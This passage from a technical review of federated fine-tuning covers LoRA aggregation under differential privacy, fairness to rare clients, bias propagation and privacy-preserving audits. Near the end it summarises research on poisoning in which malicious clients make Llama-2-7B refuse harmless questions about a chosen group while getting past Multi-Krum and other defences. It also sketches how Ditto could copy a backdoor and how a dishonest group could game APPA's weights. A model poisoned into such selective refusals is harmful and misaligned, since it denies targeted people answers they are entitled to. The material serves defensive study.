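FedSA-LoRA, from *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024), trains both matrices but sends only A to the server, on the idea that A holds general knowledge and B holds client-specific knowledge. In the first example, both clients receive A = 2 and keep their own B, so their corrections become 2 and 6. This avoids aggregation error because the clients don't have to share a single model.

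The usual privacy proof requires noise in B's training as well as A's, even though B never leaves the client. A's later gradients depend on B, so if B is trained on private records without noise, one record can affect the gradients of all the others. A is also the matrix whose gradient DAGER uses to recover text, and FFA-LoRA never sends it.

### Letting A change under privacy

Several successors to FFA-LoRA try to keep its tolerance of noise without permanently freezing A. Most rely on the rule that computations on already noised values cannot weaken a privacy guarantee.

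In FedSVD, clients train and send only B, with noise. The server multiplies the average B by the current A and splits the product by singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions. The new A consists of those directions, each with length 1, and the new B holds the rest. In Lee and colleagues' tests at ε = 6, FedSVD's average accuracy was 76.8, compared with 68.0 for FFA-LoRA. But when they gave clients the most dissimilar data, FedSVD, FFA-LoRA and ordinary LoRA all failed.

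The reason for the gain is unclear. Each row of the new A is a combination of the old rows, so A's rows stay in the space spanned by its random initial rows (as long as B has full rank, which the noise practically ensures). With plain gradient steps, rotating A's rows within that space should change neither the training nor the effect of the noise. Yet FedSVD scored 73.0 on MNLI, while a fixed A with perpendicular rows of length 1 scored 57.0.

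RoLoRA, an earlier method, lets A reach new directions by having all clients train B in one round and A in the next. Each average is therefore exact, and only one matrix receives noise at a time. Kim and colleagues' AS-LoRA instead chooses for each layer and round the matrix expected to reduce error more. At ε = 1, AS-LoRA averaged 77.6 across their tests, compared with 71.9 for FFA-LoRA and 65.4 for RoLoRA. FedSVD roughly matched AS-LoRA on MNLI but needed more server computation.

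AS-LoRA also tested the aggregation error directly. When each client chose which matrix to train, accuracy on MNLI at ε = 1 fell from 77.5% to 34.5%, close to guessing.

Kim and colleagues say that choosing the matrix does not weaken privacy. This is true only if the scores used to choose it are computed entirely from noised values. Part of each score compares the client's error at two nearby settings of the weights, and this comparison would also need protection if it used the private examples directly.

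Liu and colleagues' LA-LoRA switches between updating B and updating A at every local step, and smooths the noisy gradients. It scored 82.4 on MNLI at ε = 1, compared with 81.1 for FFA-LoRA and 79.9 for ordinary LoRA. Alternation removes the xy term only within a single step, because after two steps both matrices contain noise. Both matrices have also changed by the end of the round, so averaging them separately on the server is inexact again.

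*Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (May 2026) describes a version of FFA-LoRA in which the server clips the clients' B matrices and adds the noise, so clients have to trust the server. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (May 2026) has clients fine-tune with differential privacy and share only their models' answers to public prompts instead of adapters. The answers have the same privacy guarantee as the local training, but the privacy losses add up across rounds, so ten rounds at ε = 0.5 give a total ε of 5.

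### What the server receives

Secure aggregation gives the server only sums, which rules out methods that multiply each client's matrices together.

| Method | Clients send | Sums are enough | Tested with privacy noise | Clients' ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | A and B | Yes | ε from 1 to 6 | Equal, unless padded |
| FFA-LoRA | B | Yes | ε from 1 to 6 | Equal |
| FedEx-LoRA | A and B | No | ε = 6 | Equal |
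| FLoRA | A and B | No | ε = 6 | Any |
| FedSVD | B | Yes | ε from 1 to 6 | Equal |
| AS-LoRA | A or B for each layer, and scores | Yes | ε = 1 and 3 | Equal |
| LA-LoRA | A and B | Yes | ε from 1 to 3 | Equal |

Clients could get an exact average under secure aggregation by sending the product BA, but for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, that is 64 times as much data as a rank-8 adapter.

The experiments with these successors to ordinary LoRA included only honest clients. Ordinary adapters also cause a problem for robust aggregation. Clients at (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) make the same correction, but a rule that compares their matrices would measure a large distance between them. With a shared A, equal corrections normally mean equal B's, and with FedSVD's perpendicular rows the distance between two B's equals the distance between the corrections. Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean could then at least compare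 the right quantities, though the server would have to see every client's B. Noise added by the clients could still hide an attacker.

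## Rare clients: served worst, and mistaken for attackers

Most of the adapter comparisons give one accuracy figure for the shared model. That figure can be high even when the model barely works for some clients, typically those with little data or unusual data. Pretraining might protect these clients, since a pretrained model needs fewer examples to learn a task.

### A pretrained model and its worst-served client

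Naseer and Shoaib (2026), in *When More Parameters Hurt*, tested this expectation on sorting news articles into four topics. They compared TextCNN, a network with 2.7 million weights and no pretraining, to DistilBERT, a pretrained model with 66 million weights, with rank-8 LoRA adapters added. Ten simulated clients shared 120,000 articles, and the server combined their updates with FedAvg. A parameter α set how unevenly the topics were split among the clients. All clients had a similar mix of topics at α = 5, but at α = 0.1 most of each topic went to a few clients, and client sizes ranged from 118 to 34,742 articles. The table gives accuracy in percent.

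| α | TextCNN: average | TextCNN: worst client | DistilBERT: average | DistilBERT: worst client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.6 | 54.5 | 80.8 | 30.7 |
| 0.5 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| 1.0 | 94.9 | 89.3 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| 5.0 | 97.8 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 91.3 |

When clients differed moderately, DistilBERT served them more evenly than TextCNN. But at the most extreme setting, accuracy for DistilBERT's worst client was 50 points below the average, compared with 32 points for TextCNN. DistilBERT's average accuracy passed 75 percent by round 5, when the worst client was still at 2 percent. That client's accuracy then swung between 15 and 32 percent for the rest of the run, a problem that an operator watching only the average would have missed.

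Naseer and Shoaib think the large clients pull the adapters towards their own topics and overwrite what the small client has learned. They tried to correct this by giving small clients more weight. Each client's weight for the adapter was proportional to (1/nₖ)^β, where nₖ is its number of articles. The smallest client counted 1.8 times as much as the largest at β = 0.1 and 17 times as much at β = 0.5. After 20 rounds, the worst client scored 20.5 percent with ordinary FedAvg, 19.6 percent with β = 0.1 and 17.4 percent with β = 0.5.

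They conclude that the small client's update points in an unhelpful direction, so extra weight can't help. A simpler possibility is that the update is too small. Each client went through its data once per round in batches of 32, so the smallest client took four training steps and the largest took 1,086. The update after four steps is probably so small that multiplying its weight by 17 makes little difference. Averaging A and B separately may also contribute, since the error this causes grows as clients differ, and TextCNN doesn't have it.

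The comparison is shaky because it uses only one random division of the data, and TextCNN clients made five passes through their data per round while DistilBERT clients made one. On a second dataset, of tweets, the result at α = 0.1 reversed, with a gap of 43 points for DistilBERT and 63 for TextCNN. For the news articles, Naseer and Shoaib report 54.5 percent for TextCNN's worst client at α = 0.1 in their results table, but about 32 percent in parts of their text. If the lower figure were right, the two models would be almost level.

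I would also not read much into DistilBERT's perfect evenness at α = 1 and α = 5. Naseer and Shoaib scored each client on the common test articles from the topics it held. At those settings practically every client holds all four topics, so all ten are scored on the same articles with the same model and must score the same. TextCNN's clients should then tie as well, but they don't, so the two models probably weren't evaluated the same way. That leaves only the warning about extreme differences, which is preliminary.

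### Languages the model knew less well

Clients with plenty of data can also be served badly. Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *Optimizing Multilingual LLMs via Federated Learning*, gave eight clients 48,960 training examples each, in eight languages. Their model, Salamandra-2B, had been pretrained on far more English, Spanish and German than Serbian, Croatian or Basque. In one setting, each client had examples in a single language. In another, 15 percent of a client's examples were in its main language and the rest were split equally among the other seven.

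The table shows ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer, from 0 to 1. The "own language" column averages the scores of models that were each trained on a single language and tested in that same language.

| Languages | Before training | Federated, one language each | Federated, mixed clients | Own language alone | All data pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
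| English, Spanish, German | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.263 | 0.270 | 0.278 |
| Catalan, Danish | 0.184 | 0.213 | 0.229 | 0.241 | 0.246 |
| Serbian, Croatian, Basque | 0.093 | 0.149 | 0.173 | 0.187 | 0.189 |

Federated training helped every language, and the weakest ones most. Mixing languages within clients raised scores by a further 5 percent for the strongest group of languages, 8 percent for the middle group and 16 percent for the weakest. Sant and colleagues attribute the gain from mixing to reduced drift, because clients with similar mixtures update the model in similar directions.

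However, every language did better with its own model than with the shared one. When each client held one language, the shared model scored 7 percent below the separate models in the top group, 11 percent below in the middle group and 20 percent below in the bottom group. Speakers of the languages that the original model handled worst therefore lost the most by sharing. Sant and colleagues report that the federated model beats the "average" single-language model in every group, but that average includes results such as the English model's performance on Basque.

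Part of the difference comes from the length of training. The federated run with one-language clients ended after about 11,200 optimisation steps, whereas the Basque model trained for about 70,000, under a stopping rule that waited longer for improvement. Sant and colleagues think the federated run had stopped improving. Operators also can't use mixing as a remedy, because it would mean moving text between clients. The mixed setup applies to federations whose members are already multilingual.

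### Federated preference training

A model can also serve groups unevenly because they want different things from it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce responses that people score highly. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) studies a federated version in which each client is a group of people, such as one country's survey respondents. The server holds the model and sends its responses to the groups. Each group scores them with a small model that predicts its members' opinions, and returns only the scores, called rewards. The server has to combine these into a single reward for training.

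Averaging favours whatever most groups like. Taking the lowest reward protects the worst-served group but ignores everybody else. APPA keeps a running score h for each group, made up of 80 percent of the old score and 20 percent of the latest average reward, and computes a weight for each group g:

α(g) = exp((1 − h(g))/0.1) / Σ exp((1 − h(j))/0.1), summed over all groups j

If two groups have running scores of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The server multiplies each reward by its group's weight and combines the results with a formula similar to a weighted average. Once the groups' rewards are almost equal, the server goes back to plain averaging.

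Srewa and colleagues tested this on two multiple-choice opinion surveys, one of many countries and one of US demographic groups. In the harder of two tasks, the model had to rank the answers by popularity within a group. Each answer in the right place adds to the score, and answers near the top add more. The table shows the score of the worst-served group.

| Model | Countries: average | Countries: lowest | Countries: APPA | US groups: average | US groups: lowest | US groups: APPA |
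|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The abstract's improvement of "up to 28%" comes from the country survey, where Gemma's score for its worst country was 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with APPA. The original Gemma model had scored 0.434, but a first stage of fine-tuning, on the most common answer to each question, cut that to 0.329. Averaging then recovered only part of the loss, while APPA finished 6 percent above the original score. Among the American groups, APPA's gains over averaging were between 2 and 10 percent, and for two of the three models the simple rule of taking the lowest reward helped the worst group more than APPA did. When the task was to predict what share of a group would choose each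 answer, most gains were between 2 and 4 percent.

The rewards APPA uses come from a model's guesses about each group, and that model was also trained with FedAvg. If its guesses are less accurate for countries with little survey data, APPA may be fitting the language model to inaccurate guesses about them.

A group gains influence in APPA by reporting low rewards, but Srewa and colleagues tested no dishonest groups. Suppose nine honest groups have running scores of 0.8, and a tenth keeps its score at 0.3 by scoring every response low except the ones it wants the model to learn. The formula above would then give the tenth group 94 percent of the total weight.

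### What filters do to honest minorities

Any rule that helps clients the model serves badly has this weakness, because an attacker may send the same thing as those clients. Suppose ten clients each send one number. Seven honest clients send 1, two honest clients with unusual data send 3, and an attacker also sends 3. The honest clients' average is 13/9, or about 1.44.

To protect against up to three attackers, a server can use the trimmed mean and discard the three highest and three lowest values. That leaves four 1s, so the result is 1 and the two unusual clients have no influence. Multi-Krum, set to allow for three attackers and keep seven updates, also gives 1. The plain average is 1.6, which is closer to the honest clients' average than either robust rule's result, but it is still a bad choice because the attacker could have sent 100 and moved it to 11.3.

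Trimming one value from each end would give 1.5, which is closer still. But the server cannot determine whether there is one attacker or three, and if all three clients at 3 were attackers, the honest average would be 1. This ambiguity is why Allouah and colleagues' lower limit on the error includes a heterogeneity term.

Fairness methods err in the other direction. For example, q-FedAvg gives more weight to clients on whose data the model has a high loss. If the shared model is at 1, those clients include everyone whose data favour 3, so the attacker gains weight along with the two clients the method is meant to help.

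*Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) described both failures and reported that fairness methods of the time could leave federated training highly exposed to malicious devices. Defences against attacks can also harm fairness. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 121 papers, cites 2023 work by Touat and Bouchenak on defences that misclassify under-represented clients as adversaries. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* (2025) found that three methods for robust training can introduce unfairness. According to Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2025), existing defences assume that clients' data are alike and become ineffective when they are not. Filters may then both discard honest clients and miss malicious ones.

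Exclusion from one round hardly matters for a phone, but an institution that a filter excludes round after round may lose payment, reputation and any influence on a model it will later use. Taik and colleagues therefore ask operators to weigh the harm of excluding an honest client against the harm of missing an attacker. They also criticise "collaborative fairness", which rewards clients according to how much they contribute to the shared model and is the subject of almost a third of the papers they reviewed. Some of these schemes deliberately give a worse model to clients that contribute little. Such a scheme, though described as fair, would penalise a hospital with few or unusual patients, and those patients would bear the consequences.

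### Telling rare data from wrong labels

A second measure might separate rare clients from corrupted ones when the two look alike by the first. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried this with image classifiers in *FedPCA*. A model has a high loss on rare images because it was trained on few of them, and on mislabelled images because the labels are wrong. Filters that use only the loss cannot tell the two apart.

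Wu and colleagues simulated rare clients by adding visual noise to the images of a minority of clients, and corrupted clients by changing labels at some of the others. They then added a robust method to each of four fairness methods. The table gives accuracy on whichever kind of image, ordinary or rare, the model handled worse. The corrupted clients, whose labels were all wrong, made up 10 percent of the federation for the skin disease photographs and 20 percent for CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images.

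| Fairness method + robust method | Skin disease: fairness only | Skin disease: both | CIFAR-10: fairness only | CIFAR-10: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q-FedAvg + median | 43.4 | 38.7 | 65.7 | 63.1 |
| FedCE + RFA | 42.0 | 39.0 | 59.8 | 61.4 |
| FedGA + FedCorr | 48.0 | 22.7 | 58.5 | 45.1 |
| FedISM + FedNoRo | 37.4 | 29.2 | 69.1 | 76.5 |

On the skin photographs, adding a robust method lowered the worst accuracy in all four pairs. Two ended below plain FedAvg's 37.8 and the other two barely above it. On CIFAR-10, two of the pairs improved. Whether the methods conflict therefore depends on the data and on which ones an operator combines.

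FedPCA's second measure, a dispersion score, is how far apart the model's internal representations of different classes lie. It needs no labels. If the model separates a client's images well and their labels are correct, the client's loss should also be low. The method works in four steps.

1. Each client computes its loss and its dispersion score under the current model and sends both numbers to the server.
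2. The server sorts the clients into three groups. Those with low loss and high dispersion hold common data, and those with high loss and low dispersion hold rare data. Clients whose loss is too high for their dispersion probably have wrong labels.
3. Clients in the mislabelled group either sit out the round or train only on images that the model classifies confidently, using the model's labels instead of their own.
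4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with reliable labels and low dispersion, which means to rare data.

On the skin photographs, this raised the worst accuracy to 54.4 percent and the average from 52.8 to 59.1 percent. Some of the gain may come from a training technique that Wu and colleagues borrowed from FedISM, but FedISM itself did poorly here.

The method handles honest clients with bad labels better than attackers. Clients compute both numbers themselves, so a malicious client can report a high loss and a low dispersion score to receive the extra weight reserved for rare data. The dispersion score also depends on a fixed list of classes, so a language model that writes free text would need a different measure in its place.

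### A personal model for each client

The methods so far look for one model that suits everybody. Ditto gives up that aim. The clients train a shared model w in the usual way, and each client k also trains a personal model v on its own data by minimising

F(v) + (λ/2) · ‖v − w‖²

F(v) is the model's loss on the client's data. The second term penalises distance from the shared model, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. At λ = 0 each client trains alone, and as λ grows the personal model approaches the shared one.

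In the ten-client example, suppose the server used the trimmed mean, so w = 1, and an unusual client's loss is ½(v − 3)². The personal model that minimises the sum is v = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is 3 at λ = 0, 2 at λ = 1 and 1.2 at λ = 9. The personal model undoes some or all of the harm that trimming did to the unusual client, and the majority clients' models stay at 1.

A small λ also limits the damage if the server does not filter. When the attacker sends 100 and the server takes the plain average, w is 11.3. A majority client ends up at 6.2 with λ = 1, but at 1.9 with λ = 0.1. But a client cannot just set λ to zero, because it may have too little data to find the right value on its own.

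Li, Hu and colleagues tested Ditto against three kinds of attack: wrong labels, random updates, and malicious updates enlarged to dominate the average. Averaged over their datasets and attacks, honest devices' accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher with Ditto than with the strongest of the robust methods they compared, which included Krum, Multi-Krum and the median. Ditto also reduced the variance of accuracy across devices by about 10 percent compared with the leading fairness methods, at similar or better average accuracy. In nearly all their tests, plain FedAvg trained the shared model, so the protection came from the personal models alone. Training both models side by side worked better than fine-tuning the shared model only at the end, particularly after an attack.

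Keeping a personal model adds little privacy risk. The model stays with the client and does not affect the update to w, so the server receives the same information as it would without it. Secure aggregation and privacy noise on the shared updates can stay in place. If nothing protects the shared updates, they are as readable as before. Letting a hospital's staff or patients query its personal model also carries a risk, because that model was trained on patient records without any noise.

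The main drawback is that each client trains two models per round, which roughly doubles its computation if both take the same number of steps. It also has to store both. With LoRA, the second model could be a second adapter on the same frozen weights, which would add little storage but wouldn't shorten the training. Someone also has to choose λ. A client could test several values on held-out examples, but a client with 118 examples has few to spare.

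Ditto's robustness results may not carry over to backdoors, because Li, Hu and colleagues measured robustness by accuracy on honest devices, which a backdoor leaves intact. Ditto's objective could also copy a backdoor into an honest client's personal model. Suppose the example has a second weight that affects the output only when a trigger appears, and the attacker has set it to 5 in the shared model. The honest client's data never contain the trigger, so its loss is the same whatever that weight is. Only the penalty for distance from w acts on the weight, and it pulls the weight to 5. At λ = 1 the unusual client would end up with 2 for the first weight, a fair compromise, and 5 for the second, which is the whole backdoor. The weights in a real network are not so separate, but any λ above zero pulls the personal model towards the shared one wherever the client's own data do not determine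 the weights.

### Whether this holds for language models

In May 2026 Naseer and Shoaib wrote that nobody had evaluated Ditto on language tasks with pretrained models. They suggested that personal models might help their worst-served client but left testing this to later work.

The multilingual study indirectly supports the fairness half of the argument. Training a model on one language alone is equivalent to Ditto at λ = 0, and in all eight languages this model did better than the shared federated model, with the largest relative gains for Serbian, Croatian and Basque. Pooling all the data did better still in most languages, so clients can learn from one another, and a λ above zero might do better than either the single-language or the shared federated model. Sant and colleagues did not try such a λ, and they included no attackers, so their results don't test robustness.

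Their clients also had almost 49,000 examples each. In Naseer and Shoaib's experiment, the client that most needed its own model had 118 articles to train it on. With so little data, a personal model has to stay close to the shared one, and if the server uses a filter, the shared model may have learned nothing from clients like this one.

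## Social bias: spread between clients, altered by privacy noise, planted by poisoning

A model can serve every client equally well and still be unfair to groups such as women or men. This bias can arise without an attacker, and averaging can spread it from a few clients to the rest.

### Bias that spreads through the average

*Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (Chang and Shokri, 2023) tested this with US census data. The 51 clients were the 50 states and Puerto Rico, each with 1,000 people's records for training and 2,000 for testing. In one task, the model predicted whether a person has a high income.

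They measured bias mainly by the equalized-odds gap. Suppose the model predicts a high income for 80 percent of the men who have one but only 65 percent of the women who do, a difference of 0.15. Among people with low incomes, it wrongly predicts a high one for 20 percent of men and 12 percent of women, a difference of 0.08. The gap is the larger of the two, 0.15. In general, for a prediction Ŷ, a true outcome Y and a group A,

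gap = max |Pr(Ŷ = + | A = a, Y = y) − Pr(Ŷ = + | A = a′, Y = y)|

where the maximum is over all pairs of groups a and a′ and both outcomes y. The table shows the average gap on clients' own test data when each client trained alone, when all the data were pooled, and under FedAvg.

| Task and groups | Alone | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
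| Public health coverage, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Public health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age from photographs, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

Federated training widened the gap by sex on the income task by about a third, while accuracy rose from 73.8 to 78.5 percent. But on health coverage and employment, it reduced the gaps by sex and race at least as well as pooling the data did. The abstract's general claim that federated training produces more bias than centralised training therefore holds for only some tasks. Even on the income task, more than half of the increase in the gap by sex also appeared with pooled data, and the remaining difference of 0.021 is smaller than the pooled result's standard deviation across five runs (0.030).

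Chang and Shokri trace the increase on the income task to the most biased clients, whose own models had the largest gaps. When such a client trained the shared model locally, the gap grew, and averaging then reduced it. When the least biased client trained the model, the gap shrank, but averaging undid the improvement. Clients with little bias therefore tended to get a less fair model than they could have trained alone, while heavily biased clients tended to get a fairer one.

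Part of that pattern could be statistical, because a client whose gap was large by chance when it trained alone will seem to gain from any other model. Chang and Shokri ran a more convincing second test, in which they removed one client's update at a time from each round's average and measured how the gap changed for the others. Removing a more biased client tended to help the others, and removing a less biased one tended to hurt them. This explanation fits the photographs less well. Chang and Shokri divided the photographs at random, so no client should have been much more biased than another, yet the gap still rose.

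In the income model, the bias depended heavily on 104 of 1,792 weights, or about 6 percent. These are the first-layer weights that multiply the input for sex, and biased clients made them larger. Dividing them by ten after training cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy only from 78.5 to 77.9 percent. Multiplying them by ten raised the gap to 0.96.

A server could hardly repair a language model this way. The census models were two-layer networks with a separate input for sex, but text reveals a person's sex through names, pronouns and subject matter. A language model processes these with many of the same weights it uses for everything else. Chang and Shokri left indirect signals, such as postcodes that reveal race, to later work.

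### What differential privacy costs small groups

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one contribution, which makes it harder to learn patterns that few people share. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed this with handwritten digits in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, after cutting the training examples of "8" from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97 percent of the 8s and 99 percent of the 2s. With it, at ε = 6.2, the model recognised 98 percent of the 2s but only 77 percent of the 8s.

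Both parts of the privacy mechanism contribute. At the start of training, the average gradient for the rare digit had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits, because the model had more left to learn about it. If single examples had gradients of those lengths, the clipping limit of 1 would cut a common digit's gradient to about a third and the rare digit's to a twelfth. With clipping alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93 percent.

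Noise caused most of the remaining damage. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s and about 28 of each common digit. After clipping, the 8s together could push the model by at most about 2.3 in any one direction, while the images of a common digit could push it by up to about 28. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction, which is small compared with 28 but not with 2.3.

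Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in a sentiment model trained on 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private training reduced accuracy much more on the African-American English tweets. But the task was artificial. They marked 90 percent of the tweets with an emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the group, so that the private model could learn the task in reasonable time.

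They also used federated learning to train a next-word model on posts by 80,000 Reddit users. Overall accuracy was about 18 percent with or without privacy, but the private model was less accurate for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. Users who write only common words send small, similar updates, which clipping and noise affect little. More varied writing produces larger updates, which clipping shrinks. Common words account for most correct predictions, so this loss of accuracy barely affects the average. The two models were about equally accurate for users with the largest vocabularies, although the paper says that privacy hurts users with "bigger vocabularies".

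According to *Privacy at a Price* (2024), harm is also unequal because noise causes more errors for groups whose cases lie close to the boundary between two decisions, where a small change in the model is enough to flip the result. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes adjusting clipping for each group so that no group loses more accuracy than the others. The training program then needs each example's group label, which may be the very information people want to keep private.

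### When a smaller gap means a worse model

In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the last layers of BERT, a pretrained language model, to detect toxic comments. They compared its performance on comments that mention men, women, transgender people, and white, Black and Asian people. Equalized odds generally improved as they tightened privacy.

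The gap between groups narrowed because the model caught fewer toxic comments overall. A model that caught none would have a gap of zero. On one of the two datasets, the share of toxic comments caught fell from 62 percent without privacy to 37 percent at ε = 0.5. Detection rates became more alike as they fell for most groups.

Islam and colleagues therefore prefer a measure called AUC, the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. On the larger dataset, AUC was lower at ε = 0.5 than with no privacy, by 0.097 for comments mentioning men, 0.081 for Black people, 0.016 for Asian people and 0.008 for transgender people. They conclude that privacy increases bias, but AUC for all comments also fell by 0.074, so much of what they count as bias is a general loss of quality. Transgender and Asian people had the fewest training examples but the smallest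 losses in AUC.

### VaultGemma and stereotypes

Privacy could still reduce a model's preference for stereotypes if stereotypes depend on memorised text. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, studied VaultGemma-1B, which Google pretrained from the start with differential privacy at ε = 2. They call it the only publicly available large language model pretrained this way.

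The table shows the percentage of sentence pairs in their sentence-scoring tests for which the model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. A neutral model would score 50. WinoBias uses pronouns and occupations. In its first type of sentence, readers need assumptions about the world to work out whom the pronoun refers to, while in the second type grammar is enough.

| Test | VaultGemma-1B (private) | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
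|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, word in a sentence | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoBias, type 1 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, type 2 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

VaultGemma showed less preference for stereotypes than the other models on four of the five tests, though on StereoSet it was only about two points better than the model of equal size. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that privacy weakens memorised links between groups and traits. They say the models did not differ on the second WinoBias test because grammar decides those cases. But all three models scored near 62 on that test, which means they still preferred the stereotyped version, so privacy did not remove all of the bias.

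The advantage did not reliably extend to text the models wrote. With prompts from Wikipedia, the average difference in how respectfully the models described men and women was 0.8 percentage points for VaultGemma, 5.4 for Gemma-3-1B and 4.0 for Gemma-2-2B. With prompts from a second dataset, VaultGemma had the largest difference, at 2.4 points compared with 0.9 and 2.0. Overall, it did no better than the other models on positive and negative tone.

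The classification and question-answering tests provide little evidence about bias because the models could barely do the tasks. VaultGemma predicted incomes with 49 to 59 percent accuracy, where guessing would get 50 percent. On three-option questions about people from different groups, it was right 31 to 36 percent of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Its answers to ambiguous questions showed almost no preference for stereotypes, but random answers wouldn't show one either.

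The comparison can't isolate the effect of privacy. Gemma-3-1B is the same size as VaultGemma but belongs to a newer family, and Gemma-2-2B belongs to the same family but is twice as large. VaultGemma was also slightly worse at telling meaningful sentences from irrelevant ones, so it may have learned fewer associations of every kind, including stereotypes.

VaultGemma was also trained centrally, and its guarantee protects single training examples. Federated clients usually fine-tune a model that has already learned stereotypes without privacy protection. In that setting, privacy during fine-tuning can increase stereotyped output because examples that contradict the stereotype lose influence, according to a 2024 study by Srivastava and colleagues that Tenorio and colleagues cite.

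### Refusals aimed at one group

Malicious clients can also plant bias. The attacks on safety training described earlier make a model answer harmful requests. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) studies the reverse, in which poisoned training makes a model refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or topic while still answering other questions.

In the federated test, ten clients fine-tuned adapters for Llama-2-7B over 30 rounds. The targets were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. With one malicious client, the model refused an average of 59 percent of questions about the target, and 66 percent when the client also manipulated its training objective. Refusals on other topics stayed below 10 percent, and helpfulness and safety scores barely changed.

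With two malicious clients and the Democratic Party as the target, the model refused to answer 95 to 98 percent of the questions. The defences Multi-Krum, FreqFed, MESAS and AlignIns (which compares the directions of updates) left the rate between 91 and 97 percent. Unlike in the *Safe-FedLLM* experiments, all ten clients took part in every round, so honest clients always had a clear majority.

Al Mamun and colleagues attribute this to the model's existing ability to refuse requests, because extending refusals to a new topic changes the model less than teaching it new answers. In their measurements with Multi-Krum, the malicious updates were closer to the previous shared model than the honest updates were, so a rule that looks for outliers had no basis for rejecting them.

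They demonstrated the consequences in centralised training. When 1 percent of the training data was poisoned, a medical chatbot refused 23 percent of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, but rarely refused the same questions from other patients. A system for screening job applications rejected 27 percent of suitable candidates from one university, but only 2 percent when the same CVs named a different university.

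Further training on clean data weakened the attack without removing it. After 150 passes through 1,000 harmless examples about cricket, a poisoned model still refused 27 percent of questions about men. Ordinary safety tests are unlikely to reveal the problem because they count refusals as safe. An auditor could find it without client data by asking the same question about different groups and comparing refusal rates. This works only if the auditor includes the targeted group, and an attacker can choose an unusual one.

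### Measuring gaps without seeing who belongs to which group

An auditor can use public sentence pairs and prompts to detect stereotypes and selective refusals. But to check whether a model makes more mistakes for one group of real users, the auditor needs those users' outcomes and group membership. In federated training, this information is on the clients, if anyone has recorded it.

The server can calculate an equalized-odds gap without seeing individual records. For two groups, each client counts its test cases in eight categories, one for each combination of group, true outcome and prediction. Secure aggregation then gives the server only the totals across clients. If the model classified 650 high-income women correctly and 350 incorrectly, its rate of correct classification for high-income women is 65 percent. The server calculates the other three rates the same way.

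Exact totals could still reveal something about a person in a small group, so the server or the clients can add noise. Each person appears in only one of the eight counts, so adding Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to each total gives ε = 1 for adding or removing one person. The noise shifts the rate for women by about 0.1 percentage points when the calculation includes 1,000 women, and by about 5 points when it includes 20, on top of the 11 points of uncertainty from having so few people.

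If each of 51 clients had to add that much noise to its own counts, the error would be about seven times as large, making the result for 20 women useless. Secure aggregation or a trusted execution environment (TEE) would avoid this.

Another method protects people who do not want to reveal their group even to the client. Each person reports their true group with a probability of three quarters and the other group otherwise, so no single answer is certain to be true. If the groups are equally large, this halves the measured difference between them. An auditor who measures a difference of 0.075 can double it to get an estimate of 0.15 for the true difference. The random answers give ε = 1.1 for a person's group membership, but they do not hide the prediction or the outcome. The auditor also needs more people to reach the same precision.

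Totals over all clients can hide local bias. If a model disadvantages women at one hospital and men at another, the two biases may cancel out. Finding such cases requires counts for each hospital, which reveal more and need more noise relative to their size. Repeated audits also add to the privacy loss. A dishonest client can also report false counts.

### What EU law permits

European data-protection law generally restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers of any AI system or model may use such data to detect and correct bias.

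The use must be "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed a weaker test, but legislators restored the strict one, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU's data-protection bodies had asked for strict necessity in January, according to the National Law Review.

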